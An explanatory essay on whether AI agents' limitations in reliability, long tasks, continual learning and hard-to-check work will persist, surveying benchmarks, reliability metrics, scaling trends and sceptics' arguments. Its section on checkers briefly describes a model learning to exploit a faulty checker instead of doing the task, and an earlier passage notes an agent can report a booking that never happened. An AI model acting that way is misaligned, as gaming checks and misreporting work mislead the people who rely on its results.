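# Whether the Limitations of AI Agents Will Last, and the Argument from AI Self-Improvement

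## What the question asks

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. As of the end of 2026, agents write software, manage email and calendars, and carry out parts of scientific projects, but they still fail in ways that users struggle to predict. Some researchers expect most of these failures to disappear within a few years, citing fast, steady gains on tests, while others expect them to last much longer because some weaknesses have survived several generations of models. Some also argue that because AI now contributes to AI research, it will soon remove its own weaknesses.

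Forecasts of how much work AI agents will take over depend on whether their limitations will last, and so do the returns on the data centres for which AI companies have announced more than $100 billion. Governments have to decide when to regulate without yet knowing the answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

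### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is software that lets the model act. It gives the model instructions and a list of tools, carries out any command in the model's output, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes agents as models using tools in a loop with feedback from their surroundings. The guide distinguishes agents, in which the model's output determines the next step, from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand.

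Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the example of a bug that lets anyone log in to a website by leaving the password field empty. Suppose a programmer types a short request to fix it. The model might first output a command to search the code for the login function. The scaffold runs the command and adds the matching lines to the model's input. The model then outputs an edit that rejects empty passwords, followed by a command to run the project's tests. One test might fail because the edit also locks out people who log in through another service. The scaffold adds the error message to the input, the model outputs a corrected edit, and the tests pass. The model then produces a closing message instead of a command, and the loop stops.

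An agent's early mistake, such as a wrong guess about which file handles logins, stays in the text on which every later step builds, so errors can compound. The agent's closing message also doesn't prove that it completed the task. Anthropic observes that an agent can end a run by reporting that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

A test of an agent is always a test of both a model and its scaffold, the software around it. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in each of five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks. Pass rates typically spanned 47.9 percentage points when the model changed and 8.3 when the scaffold changed. Among the five best models, the two ranges were about equal, at 7.9 and 9.6 points, partly because these models were selected for their high scores. Still, if changing only the scaffold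 moves a score by nine or ten points, some of the weakness lies outside the model, where engineers can probably fix it faster.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it does those things. A system can be capable without being reliable because a model's output is partly random. Two runs from the same starting point can take different paths, and one may succeed where the other fails.

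In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) base their definition of reliability on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and turn it into twelve metrics. Consistency means getting the same result when a task is repeated. Robustness means still working when a tool times out or a user words the request differently. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. They add safety, meaning that failures do limited damage, but leave it out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. Reliability is distinct from capability, since a strong system can be erratic and a weak one can be highly reliable within its narrow range.

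For consistency there are two standard measures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k tries at a task succeeds. The other, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all k succeed; Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service agents, which have to get the same request right for every customer. If an agent makes n tries at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates are

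pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A benchmark reports the average over all its tasks. For an agent that succeeds in three tries out of four, the average success rate is 75%. Its pass@2 is 100%, since any two of the four tries include a success, and its pass^2 is 50%, since only three of the six possible pairs contain no failure. At k = 1 both measures equal the average success rate.

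That average does little to distinguish one sort of agent from another. The first two rows below describe imaginary agents with the same average. The third gives the results Koc and colleagues report for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that had the highest average score in their study.

| Agent | Average success (pass@1) | At least one of three (pass@3) | All three (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 75% of the time on every task | 75% | 98% | 42% |
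| Always solves three tasks in four, never the fourth | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra, everyday tasks (Koc and colleagues) | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |

The agent in the top row can do every task, but not reliably. The one below it can do fewer, but a user could learn which ones to give it. GPT-6 Astra falls between them. It passed all three times in about 49% of cases, never passed in 25%, and had mixed results in the other 26%. Some of that variation may come from the grading, because another language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks and agreed with human graders on only about 90% of a sample of decisions. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the results page of the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows a similar split for GPT-5, an older OpenAI model. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always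 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Papers differ on which number they call capability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the word for the average success rate and treats success on every repeat as reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a "ceiling", at least one success in several tries, with a "floor", success every time. It also tests a form of robustness by asking each question in four closely related versions, four times each, and counting a success only if all sixteen answers are right. Its questions are easy and need a single answer and no tools, so the results concern models, not agents. Even so, small error rates add up quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.8% of single answers and 92.4% of the sets of sixteen right, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gets 91.2% and 63.0%.

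Which measure matters in practice depends largely on whether the user can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can run an agent five times and keep the version that passes, so pass@5 is the relevant number. Someone who asks for a market analysis and has no quick way to check it doesn't get this benefit from repeated runs.

### What agents could and could not do in December 2026

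The record of AI agents is very uneven. In mathematics, Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In software, METR estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the agent should succeed at a stated rate. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its tasks cannot give reliable figures above 16 hours. *sudo L7* (2026) gives coding agents problems at the level of a staff engineer, a senior technical post, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passes 52.2% of attempts, 20 points more than Fable 5.1. Results are much worse when an agent has to keep building on its own code. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the strongest of nine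 models, Claude Opus 5.5, passes 56.8% of individual steps but completes only 18.5% of whole tasks, and 31.9% of tasks at least once in four attempts. On complete physics research projects, *FrontierPhysics* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 has an 11.3% pass rate and succeeds at least once in three tries on 21.4% of tasks. Most agent failures there did not come from mistakes in physics. Agents also still fail at everyday errands, where GPT-6 Astra scores 62.5%.

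Six limitations are in dispute. Most of them appear in *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

- Results are inconsistent, so that an agent may fail today at a task it completed yesterday.
- Success becomes rarer as tasks grow longer, since small errors over many steps can add up to a large one.
- Agents have a poor sense of when they are wrong, and often state a mistake with full confidence.
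- They do not learn lastingly on the job, as a new employee would over the first few months.
- They do weaker work on tasks that are hard to check, such as strategic decisions whose effects take years to appear, than in mathematics and coding, where automatic checks give training a clear signal.
- They have difficulty in messy settings, with conflicting records, unexpected obstacles and other people to deal with.

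AISI also lists a lack of original insight among the limitations of AI agents. The mathematical results of 2026 make that claim hard to defend, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer.

The strictness of a test affects how large these limitations look. In one task, Koc and colleagues asked agents to choose a restaurant for a group dinner, using a folder that contained an outdated listing, two branches with the same name, and various limits on budget and diet. The agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. The task also required the files behind the decision, and 518 attempts failed only because agents left some of them out. A user might find that omission minor or serious, depending on how important it is to be able to check the answer.

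### What would count as lasting, and what as temporary

People who call a limitation durable can mean different things. The strongest claim is that the limitation cannot be removed, even in principle, from systems of this kind, so no amount of training, computing power or scaffolding would rid a language-model agent of it. That claim needs an argument about the nature of these systems, because a record of past failures cannot establish it. Such records also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed mathematical problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, and the list was out of date before the end of the year.

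A more modest claim is that present methods will never remove the limitation, so a new one is needed. Learning on the job is the usual example. Some experts AISI interviewed thought that AI could not take over most cognitive work without continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after release, and AISI sees no natural mechanism for it in current systems. (AISI mostly chose experts who expect further scaling of language models to be enough, so its interviews may understate how many researchers think a new approach is necessary.) This claim could be true whether the missing method is decades away or turns out to be simple. As an example of a simple method, Bengio and colleagues recall that models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

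The limitation may also be slow to fix. Suppose an agent fails at one task in ten, and its users need it to fail at no more than one in a thousand. If the failure rate halves every year, they will wait between six and seven years. If it halves every six months, they will wait a little over three. Both sides could agree on how well the agent works now and that it is improving, and still disagree about whether the weakness will last, because they expect different rates of improvement.

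"Soon" means within about one to five years, between the end of 2027 and the end of 2031. A weakness that needs a new method counts as temporary if the method arrives in 2029 and as lasting if it arrives in 2045. Closing a gap does not require perfection, since people make mistakes too. Kelly and colleagues gave human raters the original version of each of their easy questions, without calculators or web search. The raters answered 90.8% correctly, and a reviewer attributed every miss to human error. The sensible standard is the failure rate acceptable for a given job, which is much lower for paying an invoice than for drafting an email.

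"Temporary" is also ambiguous. It can mean that developers will close the gap by continuing to add computing power and data and improve their training methods at about the current pace, until failures fall below the level that matters. It can also mean that the gap will close sooner than that trend implies, because AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In the strongest form of this idea, recursive self-improvement, each gain makes the next one easier to achieve. One can accept either claim without the other. The first extends a curve that researchers have already measured, but the second needs evidence about what limits the pace of research, because past measurements alone cannot show that the curve will bend upwards. Faster research would probably help most with limitations that require a new method, and it could not help with those that are impossible to remove in principle.

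## The case that the limitations are temporary

Many people who expect these weaknesses to disappear soon think that recent trends only have to continue for a few more years, even if AI doesn't improve itself. In spring 2026 Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not tell whether progress had sped up. But he judged that even the existing trend would probably lead to something like AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) within three or four years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 90% chance that there would be "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). His hunch, at about even odds, was that it would take one to three years. Amodei sells the technology, so his confidence should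 be treated with some caution. Both forecasts imply that most of the limitations in dispute, including inconsistency and difficulty with long tasks, will go, though neither is specifically about them.

### Past claims about what AI cannot do

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, said that the "year of agents" was more likely to take a decade (Willison, 2025). By February 2026 he was writing that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work*, an agent had finished in 30 minutes a project that would have taken a weekend three months earlier. The *International AI Safety Report*, also from February 2026, judged that AI lacked mathematical insight, and that judgement went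 out of date just as quickly.

People argue from cases like these that most of AI's current limitations will also be overcome. They reason that observers have repeatedly named something AI could not do, that AI systems have often done it within a year or two, and that nothing sets the current limitations apart from earlier ones.

One problem is that these cases are not a random sample, since a sceptic who recants makes a better story than a weakness that persists. Optimists have also been wrong before. Newport points out in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that 2025 failed to become the year of the AI agent. In February, Amodei's hunch was that his country of geniuses would arrive in 2026, or perhaps 2027. With 2026 nearly over, agents still fail at many everyday errands. Karpathy's reversal is also narrower than it looks. In October, he used "agent" to mean something like an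 employee or an intern. A few months later, he praised a programming tool that still needed human direction, judgement and taste, so both of his statements could be true.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, writes that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work, but it could not. Researchers keep solving the problems he had thought decisive, such as general understanding and reasoning, yet AI still cannot do most knowledge work. This record suggests that researchers will quickly overcome obstacles once people identify them, but also that doing so will automate less work than people expect.

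The best answer to the charge of selection is forecasts recorded in advance. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026. About a month later she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the ones about software engineering already felt "much too conservative". She is only one forecaster in one field, but nobody picked out her forecast afterwards because it had failed. As for Patel's difficulty, the claim here is only that particular weaknesses will close, not that AI will then do whole jobs, and the induction gives that claim some support. It applies best to kinds of task that no system can do at all. It applies less well to inconsistency, because agents already succeed at the task some of the time, and one more success does not show that they have stopped failing.

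### Steady progress through changes of method

Until about 2024, developers got most of their gains from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, by making models larger and giving them more text. Since then, much of the gain has come from reinforcement learning and from "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer. Scores kept rising through the change. The second argument is that capability has improved fairly steadily for years, even when the methods behind it changed. If that is right, the trend will probably continue for the next few years, whichever method comes next.

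Amodei has held a version of this view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". According to the hypothesis, clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients, chiefly computing power, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a training goal that works at any scale. He told Patel that reinforcement learning now behaves as pre-training did, with performance rising in line with the logarithm of training time, and not only on mathematics contests. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a change of method need not interrupt the trend. He says laboratories won't risk a new method while more computing power still improves results with the old one. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try out proposals they already have, after which growth would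 resume from where it left off.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress has sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to earlier models only, then checked how well the curve predicted later ones. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the line for other models. The fourth measure, from a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. The three faster measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

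All growth of this kind eventually flattens. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models progress as the product of several components, each of which follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. If the components reach their steepest points at even intervals, their product grows roughly exponentially until the last component reaches its steepest point, and then levels off. A single sigmoid also fits METR's time horizons much better than an exponential does, with a mean squared error of about 27 compared with 340.

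A close fit to past data is little help in predicting when growth will slow, because the early part of a sigmoid looks almost exactly like an exponential. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how a Wharton team fitted curves to METR's data in early 2026 and projected a slowdown, which the next model contradicted. Official forecasters of solar power made the same mistake year after year. But Alexander concedes that airspeed records did level off, at about 3,500 km/h, once nobody had enough reason to pay for the next kind of engine. Epoch AI's comparison can't resolve this question, because none of the eight curves it compared was a sigmoid.

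For trends that nobody fully understands, Alexander proposes Lindy's law as a default, the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the form he uses, a trend that is t years old has this chance of lasting at least s more:

t / (t + s)

If the trend in AI began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026. It then had a 7/9 chance, or 78%, of lasting two more years, and a 7/12 chance, or 58%, of lasting five. These odds depend heavily on the starting date. Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed, and Epoch AI finds that progress sped up in 2024. The faster trend was therefore only two years old in 2026 and had a 29% chance of lasting five more. If it ends, progress might return to its earlier pace, which was not slow, rather than stop.

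Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, thinks that people who expect the trend to break now carry the burden of proof. One of his readers, Yarrow Bouchard, objected that a trend is no guide to the future without an explanation of its cause. Someone who extrapolates from a car's first seconds of acceleration will conclude that it will eventually exceed the speed of light. Bouchard is right that we can't tell how long the trend will continue without looking at what has been driving it.

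### Inputs that are still growing

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025, updated October 2026) names four drivers of progress: larger base models, training models to reason, longer thinking time, and scaffolds for multi-step tasks. All four use computing power. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a LessWrong forum post from early 2026, cites an estimate that compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year. The argument is that capability rises with these inputs and that the inputs will keep growing for several more years, so capability will keep rising.

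Revenue pays for some of the growth and attracts investment to pay for the rest. Todd estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

Developers are also buying more training tasks. Reinforcement learning needs environments, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program with a job to do and a way to score the result. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build them. Patel takes this as a bad sign, since a system that learned as people do would not need special training to use Excel. Amodei answers that the aim is for models to generalize, not to learn each skill separately, and he expects a wide enough range of environments to achieve this, as broader training text did for earlier models. GPT-1, an early OpenAI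 model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and coped badly with other text, but GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to manage things it had never seen, such as continuing a list that paired house sizes with prices.

None of these inputs can grow at the current pace for long. 80,000 Hours does not expect the growth to last much beyond 2030. Sustaining it after that would cost trillions of dollars, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning may slow sooner. While reinforcement learning takes up 1% of training compute, a developer can increase it tenfold and add only 9% to the total. Once it takes up half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. *METR Time Horizons* therefore expects progress to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

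Companies also have to commit money before they know their revenue. Amodei told Patel that data centres take a year or two to build or reserve. If Anthropic ordered enough compute for revenue of $1 trillion a year and then earned $800 billion, it would go bankrupt, so it orders less than his technical forecasts might suggest. A data centre needs chips, a building and a large supply of electricity, and Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* puts the average construction time at roughly two years, with some projects already late by the end of 2025. Demand may be growing faster than supply. Todd found that the price of renting AI chips, which used to fall by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months.

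Defenders of the argument mostly accept these limits but reply that they will come too late to matter. If construction takes two years, the projects that companies began in 2026 will add capacity in 2028, and growth only has to last until about 2030 for the argument to hold. A slowdown would also leave earlier gains in place. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years at the faster pace would make agents' time horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, even if the old pace then returned. But this reply makes the argument depend on what happens by about 2030. 80,000 Hours concludes that either AI will reach the point where it can sustain its own progress, or progress will start to slow. Without self-improvement, a weakness that remains in 2031 could take much longer to disappear.

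### Remedies that engineers already have

Each of the main weaknesses of AI agents has at least one known remedy, and these remedies tend to work better with more computing power and stronger models. If both claims are true, closing the gaps requires engineering and money but no new discoveries.

The remedy for failures on long tasks is to train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning. Developers set up an environment, such as a faulty copy of a company's code, with tests that pass only when the fault is fixed. The model attempts the repair many times, perhaps for hours each time. The environment scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Those choices include rereading an error message or undoing a bad edit, so over thousands of tasks a model can learn to recover from its mistakes before they compound. The method takes a lot of computation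 because hours of work may yield a single score, which doesn't show which of several hundred steps went wrong. Under the logarithmic pattern that Amodei describes, each further gain also takes more training than the last. If doubling the amount of training raises the success rate by five points, gaining another five requires doubling it again.

A second model can help catch mistakes that an agent does not notice. The scaffold gives the other model the finished work and the original request, and asks it to look for faults. If the reviewer reports any, the scaffold sends its comments back to the agent for another try, and if faults remain after a few rounds, it passes the job to a person. Suppose an agent gets 80 invoices out of 100 right, and the reviewer catches 16 of the 20 bad ones but also rejects 8 good ones. Of the 76 invoices that pass, 4 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20%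 to about 5%. This requires an extra model run for every invoice, and 24 invoices have to be redone. The reviewer is less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, which may happen if both models learned from similar data.

External memory is a partial substitute for learning on the job. While it works, the agent writes notes to a file, for instance that a client wants invoices in euros. When the next task begins, the scaffold searches the file and adds the relevant notes to the model's input, but the model does not change. Notes need little storage, but they take up room in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, and a wrong note can spoil every later task. A longer context would hold more notes. Amodei told Patel that a million tokens (words or pieces of words) can amount to days of human learning, and that making the context longer still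 is an engineering problem. Long contexts need a lot of memory, because the chips have to hold intermediate results for the whole text while the model runs. Models may also get worse on long texts if they trained on short ones.

Patel was not convinced that this would be enough. He had tried for years to hand over simple editorial jobs, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. The models' work was about a seven out of ten, and he could not coach them to improve, as he would an employee. Amodei replied that users of Anthropic's coding agent rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. But programming is a favourable case, as Patel pointed out, because the code itself records much of what a newcomer needs to know, and few other jobs have such a written record.

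The obvious remedy for inconsistency is to have the scaffold run the agent on the same task up to, say, ten times, test each result with a checker, and give the user the first one that passes. Ten attempts cost ten times as much as one. Another option is to let a single agent keep working with feedback. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave five models 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, and their average scores closely followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time. Extra hours help, but along most of such a curve each further gain takes a multiple of the time already spent.

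Selection depends on the checker, and more attempts cannot make up for a bad one, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and f the chance that the checker passes a wrong one, and assume that it passes every right one. The chance that an accepted answer is right is then

p / (p + (1 − p) f)

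The chance that an accepted answer is right does not depend on how many attempts the agent makes. If the agent is right half the time, and the checker passes every right answer and one wrong answer in ten, an accepted answer has a 91% chance of being right. On a harder task, where the agent is right one time in ten, the chance is 53%.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this with short programming problems. They had models available in 2024 write dozens or hundreds of solutions to each problem, used each problem's ordinary tests as the checker, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to find which accepted solutions were correct. Weaker models got more wrong solutions past the checker, and many of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, even with unlimited tries. When the researchers assumed that a wrong solution did four times as much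 harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. Models solve the easy problems in the first few tries, so a solution that passes later probably belongs to a hard problem, where false passes are more common. If wrong solutions do enough harm, the best number of attempts is zero.

Programs that check mathematical proofs are an exception. They do not accept wrong proofs, so f is zero and extra attempts can only help. This is probably part of why AI has done so well in mathematics. In other fields, faulty checkers are a problem for reinforcement learning on long tasks as well as for selection, because a model that learns from the attempts a faulty checker accepts may learn to exploit the checker instead of doing the task.

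Supporters of the remedies can reply that both numbers in the formula can be improved. In the same experiments, stronger models produced fewer of the errors that a checker misses, so ordinary progress raises the ceiling. Engineers can also write better tests, as the larger hidden set shows. Where results are easy to check, these improvements may greatly extend what agents can do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecast from an AI safety group, predicted that by the end of 2026 agents would succeed half the time at some software tasks that take a person years, provided that the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. It predicted 90% success only for tasks that take a person hours or days.

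For tasks that are hard to check, the argument depends on skills carrying over from tasks that are easy to check. Amodei told Patel that he already sees substantial carry-over, but his one "little bit of fundamental uncertainty" is about hard-to-check tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

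## The case that the limitations will last

People who expect agents' weaknesses to last give different reasons, and refuting one does not refute the others. Some think the weaknesses cannot be removed even in principle, others think removing them will take a new method, and others think only that the repairs will be slow.

### Limits on computation

Sikka and Sikka (2025) make the boldest claim. In *Hallucination Stations*, they argue that language models can neither carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity nor check whether another system has done them correctly. They use "hallucination" to cover both wrong answers and right answers that a model reaches by luck.

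Their argument starts from the amount of arithmetic a model does. A model splits its input into N tokens and represents each as a list of d numbers. To produce the next token, it compares every token with every other, which takes roughly

N² × d

operations. This number depends on the length of the input and not on how hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka gave a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, inputs of 17 tokens, and it always performed 109,243,372,873 operations, whether the request was to explain renewable energy or to solve a number puzzle.

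They then apply a theorem that Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, raising a computer's time limit lets it solve some problems it otherwise couldn't. So some tasks need more than N² × d operations, and a model limited to that number cannot complete them. One example is listing every string of k tokens from a set of n, since there are n^k of them. Another is multiplying two n × n matrices by the ordinary method, which takes n³ multiplications. They extend the conclusion to agents, because an agent's decisions come from a language model, and to checking answers. To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, an agent that compares it with every alternative must check about 10^17 routes. A second agent has the same limit as the first, so it can't confirm the first one's work.

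The argument is weak where it moves from a single token to a whole answer. N² × d is the number of operations for one token, and the model repeats the calculation for every token it produces. Listing all strings of 20 tokens from a set of two means writing about a million strings, or 21 million tokens, which takes 21 million rounds of calculation. The computation therefore grows with the length of the answer, although this answer would take a great deal of computation and be far too long for a context of a million tokens. The matrix example has a different fault. If the prompt contains both matrices, it is at least 2n² tokens long, so N² × d is at least 4n⁴ × d, which is already more than n³. The model may still get the product wrong, but a shortage of operations would not be the reason.

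Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models can get round the limit by writing out long working, because each step has the same limit and the token budget is far too small for many complex tasks. They cite research at Apple in which reasoning models failed on harder versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The limit on each step matters little, since every computer builds long calculations out of small steps. The token budget is a real constraint, but more money and longer contexts can relax it. People face a similar constraint, since the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs, more than anyone would want to write out by hand.

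An agent does not have to write out the moves either, because it can write a short program that lists them, and the scaffold can run that program on an ordinary processor. Tools also weaken the claim about checking. The figure of 10^17 routes applies only if the checker uses no shortcuts, a condition that Sikka and Sikka state. A standard method that stores the best partial route for each set of cities needs about n² × 2^n steps for n cities. For 20 cities, that is roughly 420 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Many other results, such as proofs in Lean, are much easier to check than to produce.

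Sikka and Sikka concede that their result concerns individual language models, that several models together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and that composite systems may reduce the problem. An agent with a terminal is already a composite system. The part of their argument that still applies is that some tasks need more computation than is feasible, which is equally true for people and conventional software.

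The argument also has little to do with the failures that users complain about. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), which makes a related case, lists as a limitation that it does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational reach. Most of the disputed failures occur on such problems. For example, the agents in the *ShellBench* test that chose the right restaurant but left out the supporting files were not short of computing power. A proof that some errors are unavoidable also does not set a minimum rate for them, as the title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) indicates.

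### A missing model of the world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue that language models learn patterns in text without acquiring an adequate world model, a problem that more computation would not solve. A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they would change if someone acted. An agent without an adequate one cannot reliably predict what its actions will do, so it plans badly. In 2022 LeCun proposed systems that learn, largely from video, to predict in abstract terms what will happen next. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit facts and rules. In 2023 he and Douglas Lenat suggested that language models could learn from Cyc, a vast hand-built store of common-sense knowledge.

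*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that fine-tuning will not eliminate hallucination, because the transformer, the design behind most language models, produces coherent language without any grounding in the world. In a transformer, a word gets its significance from its relations to other words. The model can therefore reproduce causal patterns that people often write down, such as heat melting ice, but it fails in novel, ambiguous or counterfactual cases.

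LeCun offered a test of his view in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text alone. Within about a year, OpenAI's models could say what would happen to the object. At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models as the central component of an AI system. Almost two years later they are still at the centre of the leading agents, but the five years don't end until January 2030.

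In 2022, Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* and offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI managed three of them. The five were following a film, reliably answering questions about a novel, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description, and turning any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

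The prediction about proofs looks close to failing, now that AI has helped to produce computer-checked work on some of the hardest problems in mathematics. The one about code has held up much better. *AI's Reliability Gap*, a 2026 essay, cites SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 programming tasks on which earlier code had security flaws. The best combination of model and scaffold, which used Claude Fable 5, wrote working code in 72.6% of attempts but secure code in only 29%. Anthropic has since released stronger versions of that model, though a score of 29% is a long way from bug-free. (The kitchen would need a robot, so it says little about language models.)

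LeCun and Marcus have generally predicted poorly when they named something language models could not learn, and better when they doubted that the models would be dependable. Their underlying claim is harder to judge. Neither a correct nor a wrong answer about the table proves whether a system has a world model, since the system may answer correctly only because it has read enough similar sentences.

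An agent can also get information that a model on its own cannot. When it edits a program and a test fails, it can learn something from the error message that was not in its training text. It can partly make up for poor foresight by trying things and looking at the results. This works well in a copy of a company's code, where a bad edit does no harm, but badly for a bank transfer. Marcus can fairly add that proof checkers and programming languages are systems of explicit rules, so the most successful agents have moved some way towards the hybrid he recommends. However, they have done so by adding tools to language models, not by replacing the models.

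### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy's scepticism is more practical. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that companies did not yet hire agents in place of interns because the agents "just don't work". He said they were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer properly, and could not learn continually. He thought these problems were all tractable but difficult. He based his estimate of a decade on intuition and some 15 years of watching other people's predictions turn out wrong.

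Engineers count reliability in nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Karpathy's rule, which he calls the march of nines, is that each nine takes the same amount of work. If W is the total work so far and c is the work that one nine takes, then

failure rate = 10^(−W / c)

*The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (Gorman, 2026) applies the same rule to programming. Going from 90% to 99% reliability means cutting failures tenfold, which Gorman says is as hard as getting to 90% was, and going from 99% to 99.9% is as hard again. People tend to underestimate this, assuming that if a technology took N years to reach 90%, the last 10% will take another 0.1N.

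Karpathy's precedent is the self-driving car. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself in 1986, and in about 2014 Karpathy had a faultless ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo car. He then led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, in which he reckons his team gained two or three nines of reliability, or one every 20 to 30 months. At the same pace, an agent that now fails one time in ten would reach 99.9% in three to five years and 99.999% in seven to ten. In *New Paper*, a blog post about their reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say unsupervised high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach it. Karpathy's estimate of a decade therefore fits the most demanding jobs. A job that can tolerate one failure in a hundred would need only one more nine, which would take about two years.

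Even if each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, the nines can arrive faster as effort grows. Suppose that a nine takes two years at today's level of effort. Four more nines would take eight years if effort stayed level, but less than three if it doubled every year. So someone can accept the march of nines and still expect rapid improvement, as long as effort keeps growing and the extra effort is as productive as before.

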